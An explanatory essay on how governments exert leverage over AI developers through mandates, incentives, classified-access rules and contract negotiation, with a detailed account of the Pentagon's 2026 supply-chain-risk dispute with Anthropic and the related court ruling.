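# How governments exert leverage over AI companies: mandates, incentives and negotiated deals

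## What gives a government leverage over an AI company

A government has leverage over a company when it can change what the company does by changing what the company gains from agreeing or loses by refusing. This leverage has become a pressing concern for states because private firms build the most capable AI systems. Governments want these firms to supply models for military and intelligence work, give them early access to new models, protect the technology from theft, and sometimes limit what they sell.

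Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that public money drove the discoveries behind earlier strategic technologies, including nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private American investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government can direct a laboratory it pays for, but it doesn't have that authority over a privately funded company such as OpenAI.

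A developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier developer is one that trains the most capable. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX) also train large models. Most of these developers depend on Nvidia, which designs chips, and on Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out data centres. Governments bargain with these suppliers too. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, and Europe has Mistral, in France. Segal cites a count of forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe, so the US government has many more developers within reach of its laws than the EU or the British government.

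### Mandates, incentives and negotiation

A mandate is a legally binding order or rule backed by a penalty. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government used export controls, which forbid sending certain technology to foreign people or places without a licence. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied. According to Fried in *Who Governs the Machine?*, the company could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

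In an incentive-based deal, the state gives a company a benefit, such as money, chips, electricity or market access, in return for conduct that it cannot or chooses not to require by law. The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, investors, academics and civil-society groups, gives an American example. Data-centre builders could choose to apply for leases on Defense and Energy department sites with quick access to large amounts of clean power, and in return had to buy an "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors.

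In commercial negotiation, the state acts as customer, investor or gatekeeper and agrees terms with the company. In one of the clearest examples of the state as customer, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites these awards as evidence that the government wants AI for military use.

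Most real cases combine more than one kind of leverage. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, acting as a customer seeking better terms, asked Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, recounts that officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. When Anthropic refused, they designated it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of covered government work.

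A voluntary scheme can depend on a power that the government has not yet used. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. But the text raises the possibility of a later decision to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A signatory that doesn't keep its promises therefore risks facing stricter requirements in law.

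Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy, and studies of European industry have found its effect unreliable. Fear of legislation pushed firms into environmental self-regulation. But in intermodal transport (moving goods by a mix of road, rail and sea), the European Commission tried to speed up a voluntary scheme by credibly threatening to legislate, and the scheme collapsed. The threat in the September accord is much vaguer and has no date.

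A mandate can also turn into a bargain. Weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before release. The legal form of a measure is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a company is under, and it helps to look at what each side stands to lose.

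### A worked example of a threat

Suppose a contract pays a developer 200, but the government's terms would cost it 300 in engineering work, lost customers and resignations. Accepting would lose the developer 100. Its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement, is 0, so it refuses.

Now the government threatens a penalty that would leave the developer 1,000 worse off. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that the government imposes the penalty and it survives in court. Refusing is worth −1,000*p* on average and accepting is still worth −100, so the developer does better to accept only if *p* is above 10 per cent.

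| Chance that the penalty is imposed and survives | Accept | Refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | −100 | 0 | Refuse |
| 5 per cent | −100 | −50 | Refuse |
| 10 per cent | −100 | −100 | Either |
| 20 per cent | −100 | −200 | Accept |

In general, the threat works when *p* exceeds the cost of the terms minus the payment, divided by the penalty. A government that offers more money can therefore succeed with a smaller threat. At a payment of 250 the threshold drops to 5 per cent, and above 300 the developer signs without any threat. Softening the demand also lowers the threshold. If the terms cost the developer only 220 instead of 300, a 2 per cent chance is enough.

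*p* is the chance that the government acts multiplied by the chance that the courts let the penalty stand, and a developer may judge the two very differently. Suppose it puts the first at 50 per cent and the second at only 15 per cent. *p* is then 7.5 per cent, and the developer refuses. But a threat on weak legal ground can still work if the damage comes before the judgment. Suppose that a penalty which the courts eventually strike down still costs the developer 200 in lost business while the case runs. The expected loss from refusing is then half of (0.15 × 1,000 + 0.85 × 200), or 160, and the developer should accept even though it expects to win in court.

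The example also shows when threats fail. A company whose founders regard a limit as a matter of principle, or whose best researchers would quit over it, might put the cost of the terms at 5,000. The threshold probability is then 480 per cent, which is impossible, so no threat of this size will move that company. Officials who cannot tell which kind of developer they are facing may make a threat, meet a refusal, and then have to decide whether to carry it out.

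### What it costs the government to follow through

A threat is credible if the government would rather carry it out than back down, which depends partly on whether it has another supplier. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the developer's model is worth 400 to the government on the existing terms, the next-best supplier's model is worth 350, and a court fight costs 30. Carrying out the threat then costs the government 80. If making an example of one company wins easier terms worth 100 from the others, the government should go ahead. Without a second supplier, the cost rises to 430. The government would then hold back, and a developer that knew this would put *p* close to zero.

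American officials appear to be trying to avoid dependence on a single AI supplier. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", and said one aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock". Anthropic was not among them, which the German broadcaster DW attributed to the company's dispute over safety restrictions. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made diverse supply a general policy. It also requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable a system on which the military depends, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies.

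The same memorandum lets agency heads waive the termination rule for up to a year where national security requires the relationship, provided that they report each waiver to the White House within 30 days. This exception suggests that the drafters expected some terminations to hurt the government badly as a buyer. Segal points to a recent precedent, in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk while the US military was using Claude to support operations in Iran. Fried notes that the president's order to stop using the company's products gave most agencies six months to do so.

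Judging by market concentration, a government can change its model supplier far more easily than a developer can change its chip supplier. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, which is equivalent to roughly nine equal firms and well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

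That conclusion needs a qualification, because market shares reflect what customers use for ordinary work, and a rare ability may have only one or two suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The agency apparently did not want to give up Anthropic as a supplier, even though the Pentagon had punished the company about three months earlier by declaring it a supply-chain risk.

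### What each side controls

A government's first source of leverage is the law. It can fine companies, seek injunctions against them, require them to report information, and make new rules. It also awards contracts, and because it alone decides who may see its secrets, a company that wants classified work has no other customer. It uses export licences to control which chips and models may leave the country. It also owns land that companies want to build on, and it can speed up or delay their electricity supply.

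Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, count electricity among the strongest sources of leverage, since a government could cut a developer off from the grid or threaten to. This applies better to a country with a state-owned grid than to the United States, where private utilities run much of the network under state regulators and a president has no simple way to cut off a company's power. Authority is also often divided among several governments that want different things.

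Inputs such as chips and power give a government strong leverage if it can cut them off. Akimitsu observes that losing one of these inputs halts production, while a higher price barely matters to the buyer because each is a small share of the finished product's cost. He traces the general idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political power.

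Developers have leverage of their own because their models and the researchers who build them are scarce. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the number of researchers able to meaningfully advance the frontier is still relatively small. These people can resign, so a government that seized a laboratory could not count on them to keep working there. The Cairo Review argues that even in China, where the state has far more coercive power, a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind despite privileged access to computing power. A company with large private revenues can also turn down a government contract that would determine whether a smaller supplier survived.

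A developer can also refuse to cooperate by declining a contract, going to court, or keeping its methods to itself, as OpenAI did when it withheld the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4. It can also threaten to move. Singh and Reuel argue that companies could deter strict oversight in Singapore, for example, by hinting at relocation, because the country depends on technology, which made up 17.7 per cent of its economy in 2024. The threat would be less effective from an American frontier developer, because its data centres are hard to move and its technology stays subject to export controls wherever it goes.

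A government can also weaken its leverage by using it. According to The Cairo Review, each expansion of Washington's influence over releases makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more attractive. Many of the best of these are Chinese. Segal worries that overstepping would lead America's partners to distrust its technology and adopt it more slowly. Neither quantifies the effect, but if it is large, carrying out a threat would also drive away customers the government never meant to involve.

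### Earlier frameworks and where they disagree

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) argues that Washington is unlikely, for legal and political reasons, to take over the AI laboratories and merge them in a new Manhattan Project, as is popularly imagined. It also considers a takeover unnecessary, because the government can control frontier AI without owning it and probably wants only certain kinds of control. The paper lists thirteen sets of policy levers, arranged from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring through inspections to permanent government liaisons inside the company, and shareholding ranges from a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 per cent to a full buyout. Cheng and Katzke predicted that Washington would use more of these levers as its security concerns grew. A reader objected that many American industries are heavily regulated without anyone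 calling it nationalization, soft or otherwise, and one of the two writers conceded the point for monitoring and oversight.

Two years later The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is under way, but its own evidence is more mixed. The executive order of June 2026 rejects licensing and creates a voluntary process for showing the government new models before release, yet several executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access by default. Whether that counts as control depends on what would happen to a company that refused.

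The Global Network Initiative sorts government action by form into five types: binding "hard" governance, non-binding "soft" governance, investment, procurement, and diffuse and informal interventions. Each can apply to infrastructure, development or deployment. Hard governance corresponds fairly closely to mandates, investment to incentives, and procurement to negotiation. The informal category includes "jawboning", where officials threaten regulation or the loss of benefits to make developers change their models. The Pentagon's approach to Anthropic would fall under both procurement and jawboning.

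The Initiative also asks whether a government ought to use a given lever, a question Cheng and Katzke expressly leave aside. Under its test, which comes from human rights law, a measure needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate purpose, and it should be the least restrictive way of achieving that purpose. Informal pressure does poorly on legal basis because there is often no published rule to examine.

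Both of those frameworks take the government's point of view. Singh and Reuel consider both sides, using a grid in which states strengthen or constrain companies and companies strengthen or undermine states. They classify the European Union's digital laws as a state constraint on companies, and DeepSeek as a company that strengthens a state, because its models follow Chinese censorship rules and feed into surveillance systems. They reject the idea that one side can gain power only if the other loses it. They acknowledge that the grid doesn't measure power or account for countermoves, so it misses how a company's help with surveillance might first strengthen a state and later leave the state dependent on the company. This is a serious gap for a theory of leverage, because this kind of dependence determines whether an outside option is good or bad.

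Researchers disagree most sharply about how this leverage will change. Cheng and Katzke expect government control to increase step by step. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and calls the state's move into gatekeeping "structurally determined", which is hard to reconcile with how much has depended on particular refusals and court rulings. Singh and Reuel think the relationship between governments and companies shifts with the context. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments could lose their leverage. Today a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips sit in relatively few large data centres, so a state can find and monitor them. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. Even at the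 bottom of that range, a training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 370 in three years.

Some of this disagreement comes from considering different goals. Barnett is concerned with stopping dangerous development, which Cheng and Katzke doubt the US government would attempt without an agreement that included China. A government can buy a good model from one willing supplier, but to prevent a dangerous model from being built, it needs leverage over everyone who could build it.

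## Access to classified information and secret findings

A company that wants to sell AI for intelligence analysis or military planning needs permission to handle classified information, which only the state can grant. In the United States, this permission has several layers, granted by different offices, and each office can revoke the layer it grants.

### How a developer enters classified work

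A company needs a facility clearance from the government before it can hold or work with classified information. It can't apply on its own. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it and show that specific work requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that vets contractors, then examines who owns and runs the company and how much foreign influence it is under. Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify a company, but the agency can require safeguards, such as putting cleared American directors in control of the classified business. The company must also sign a security agreement, and several of its leaders, including the most senior manager and the security officer, must obtain personal clearances at the same level as the company's.

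Employees who will handle classified information are vetted individually. Each fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances and past conduct, and investigators check the answers. With rare exceptions below the Top Secret level, only US citizens qualify. AI laboratories recruit researchers from all over the world, so they may be unable to put some of their best people on a classified project.

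The model needs approval too, because it runs on cloud computers that the government has to trust. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the common security review for cloud services that agencies buy. An assessor tests the service against a list of controls, which is longer when a breach could do more harm, and officials then decide whether to authorize it. FedRAMP High is the most demanding grade, and the Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels.

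| Pentagon level | Information the cloud service may handle |
|---|---|
| Impact Level 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity data |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive data that the law protects but that is not secret |
| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

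Top Secret systems fall outside this scale and need separate approval.

Anthropic's route through this process became public when it sued the Pentagon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest cloud certifications for unclassified information, so they did not by themselves allow Claude to process classified information. Claude became available on classified networks through partners. In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that Claude would run in Palantir's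 Impact Level 6 environment. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on partners' platforms.

### What access is worth and what the state can take back

Access to classified information brought Anthropic its Pentagon award in July 2025 and, a month later, a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. It also gave the company a head start. Metz (2026) reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that until early 2026 no other company had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Slow vetting keeps rivals out, but it can also leave the government without a ready substitute. The lack of substitutes was brief here because Microsoft and Amazon, which had run classified clouds for years, were among the companies that signed the May 2026 agreements for classified networks.

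Officials also listen to suppliers with classified access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent months exchanging emails with an under secretary about where Claude was unreliable. Employees with security clearances can receive classified warnings about spies and hackers who target their company, and a laboratory with valuable models may want these warnings more than the revenue. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 8 December 2026) reports on cooperation of this kind with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests making such help part of a trade, in which companies would tell the government about powerful models that they use only internally and get better security and access to energy in return.

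Secrecy also gives the government an information advantage. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If officials broke the agreed limits, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak or an insider. The government has also classified the threshold for treating new models as covered frontier models under the June 2026 executive order.

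Officials can withdraw access at any layer. A sponsor can end the contract, which removes the reason for the clearance. The counterintelligence agency can suspend the facility clearance, and other officials can cancel a cloud authorization or an employee's personal clearance. Courts offer limited protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that an employment review board could not second-guess the decision to deny one. In *Webster v. Doe*, the same year, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. A challenge to the government's motives is therefore more likely to succeed than one to its judgment of risk.

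Losing access to classified information ends a company's secret government work but does not affect its other customers, so officials who want to put heavier pressure on a developer with large private revenues need a penalty that reaches those customers too. The vetting for access can also become evidence against the officials. The Pentagon granted Anthropic's clearance while the company's usage restrictions were in force, and the court relied on this in finding that the Pentagon had not previously seen the restrictions as a security risk.

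### When the company makes the discovery

Clearances cover secrets that originate in government, but in 2026 AI developers made discoveries of their own that officials reportedly wanted to contain. The discoveries concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Much of it depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a fast way to solve one, an ordinary software patch won't fix the weakness, and users have to move to a system built on different mathematics.

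Anthropic published some early results. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use.

On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA) announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

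A day later *The New York Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had gone further in private. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA.

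VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. He wrote that Google had made similar but lesser progress. The companies told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA denied on 8 December that it was holding the technology back, but DiMolfetta noted that the agency would not say whether it had asked for a pause. The evidence for the request is therefore two press accounts, without official confirmation.

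Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had already responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They promised stronger safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but announced no pause. They defended testing models' cryptographic skills before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

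In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reads this as pushback against restricting American companies' research. The White House nevertheless promoted the statement on social media. If the press accounts are right, the government got secrecy about the results but no public promise to stop the work, though either company may have paused privately. The secrecy doesn't prove that pressure worked, because security researchers routinely withhold details of a flaw until users can protect themselves, and both companies had their own reasons to fear theft.

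### Whether a pause would help

The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of flaws in deployed systems, but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but most cryptographers would recognize the argument.

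The objection to a pause is stronger against the worry that rivals will make the same discovery than against the worry about theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. An unpublished attack on a company's servers could be stolen, and it would not exist if the company had never looked for it. The strength of the objection also depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are. A pause gains little if they are a few months from the same result, but it could give users time to change their systems if they are years away.

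In an older case, IBM researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. IBM kept the method secret after talks with the NSA. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The method stayed secret for about sixteen years, at a time when few people outside governments worked on ciphers. Several companies now have models that do advanced mathematics, so a similar secret would probably last a much shorter time.

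Changing systems is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A pause that began in late 2026 would have to last about half a year for even these two companies to finish, and longer for banks and hospitals with older equipment.

### Could the government have ordered silence?

Officials can classify information, however dangerous, only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. This rule comes from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order lists cryptology as an eligible subject, but a result that a company finds with its own staff and computers normally doesn't meet the rule's conditions. The security manual for cleared contractors applies the same principle to information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract. Such information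 is eligible only if it builds on classified material the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The NSA can classify its own analysis of a company's finding, but this doesn't make the company's notes classified.

The reported request for a small team working with the NSA could have changed that. If the agency shared classified methods with the team, it could claim that later results built on them. Team members with clearances would also have signed secrecy agreements, which courts enforce. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information. A company that accepts such help may therefore give up a freedom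 to publish that the government could not have taken directly.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers purely private work, but only through the patent system. Patent officials show sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks an order can face two years in prison, and one who obeys can seek compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022. A company can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and purely mathematical results can't be patented anyway.

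Protests limited the NSA's use of this law in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had received a secrecy order after applying to patent an encryption device, and officials withdrew the order within months. A few years later, a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. This set a precedent for asking cryptographers to cooperate when the agency can't legally compel them.

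Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership test. Under the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel is restricted from the moment anyone creates it. This rule would cover a weapon design that an AI model generated for a private company. It doesn't cover cryptography, and Congress has passed no equivalent for that field.

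Even the nuclear rule has never had a full constitutional test. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The First Amendment makes any order against publication hard to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which Justice Byron White joined, would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. The agencies' own announcement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat would make such damage harder to prove for the 2026 findings, though officials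 could reply that publishing the methods would create that threat.

The free-speech objection is weaker against an order to stop research, because such an order restricts what a company does with its computers more than what it says. But an agency needs a law that authorizes the order, and none of these secrecy laws gives the NSA a general power to halt private mathematical research. Export controls could limit which foreigners, including a company's foreign employees, see unpublished technical details, but they largely exempt information that is already public.

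Officials can still ask a company to keep quiet. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may try to persuade a private party to stay silent or to stop helping a speaker, but may not threaten punishment to suppress speech. A company may notice a threat even when an agency doesn't spell it out. The NSA also examines unreleased models and, according to VandeHei, occasionally slows them down. A developer waiting for its next model to pass that review has a reason to agree to a request it could legally refuse.

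## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. The two sides later disagreed over a single contract term, and less than eight months after the agreement the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a step that Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls unprecedented. Anthropic then sued in two courts, so much of their correspondence is now public.

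### What the Pentagon asked for

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the company's usage policy for Pentagon platforms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks human targets without a person deciding to fire.

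In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it must first remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

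The wording matters because American law doesn't clearly forbid either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and makes senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. As for surveillance, agencies can buy commercial data about Americans, such as location records from phone apps, that they might need a warrant to collect themselves. Human analysts can read only a small part of this data, but a language model could go through nearly all of it and link records about the same person.

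Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for the task, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. The company said that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

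### From emails to an ultimatum

Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The tone stayed polite. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the proposed limits on what it knew about its models' failures and was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

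Michael later pointed to two incidents that had worried him. At a meeting on 4 December, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court records don't show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Before the department imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

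The dispute had meanwhile become public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported on the negotiations. Hegseth said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted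 each other by treating Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it, which hurt the government in court.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. President Trump answered on social media the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

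A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered his department to make the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude the same day, and the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies followed within a week.

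The legal paperwork came after these announcements. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile party that could disable or alter Claude during a war. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days.

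More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's own executives estimated that the full set of measures would reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the maximum value of the disputed agreement. The government offered no competing estimate.

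### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, each of which lets him exclude a supplier because of supply-chain risk. The laws define that risk differently, and challenges go to a different court under each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
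| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A broader range of information technology |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of act | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
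| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency can delay in an urgent case |
| Where to sue | A federal district court, under general administrative law | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress wrote the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers would hide malicious code in military equipment. It therefore left out the hearings contractors normally get before they are excluded. Instead, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

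Section 3252 also partly bars lawsuits when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, one being that it may protect only the decision to withhold information, not the designation itself. The government eventually filed its whole record on the public docket.

The 2018 law has its own review procedure, under which a supplier petitions the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) directly. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and on 9 March it filed one in San Francisco and the other in Washington. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) notes that it did not receive the formal determination under § 4713 until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

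### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude through ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August, Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

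To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found all three. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one of the factors that raised the risk.

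The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin held that the government had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted clearances, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute.

The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts apply when the state acts as an employer or a customer. That test weighs the speaker's rights against the state's interest in running its operations. Lin replied that the government had gone beyond ending contracts, as a customer would, by banning Anthropic from the whole government and telling private firms to boycott it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test.

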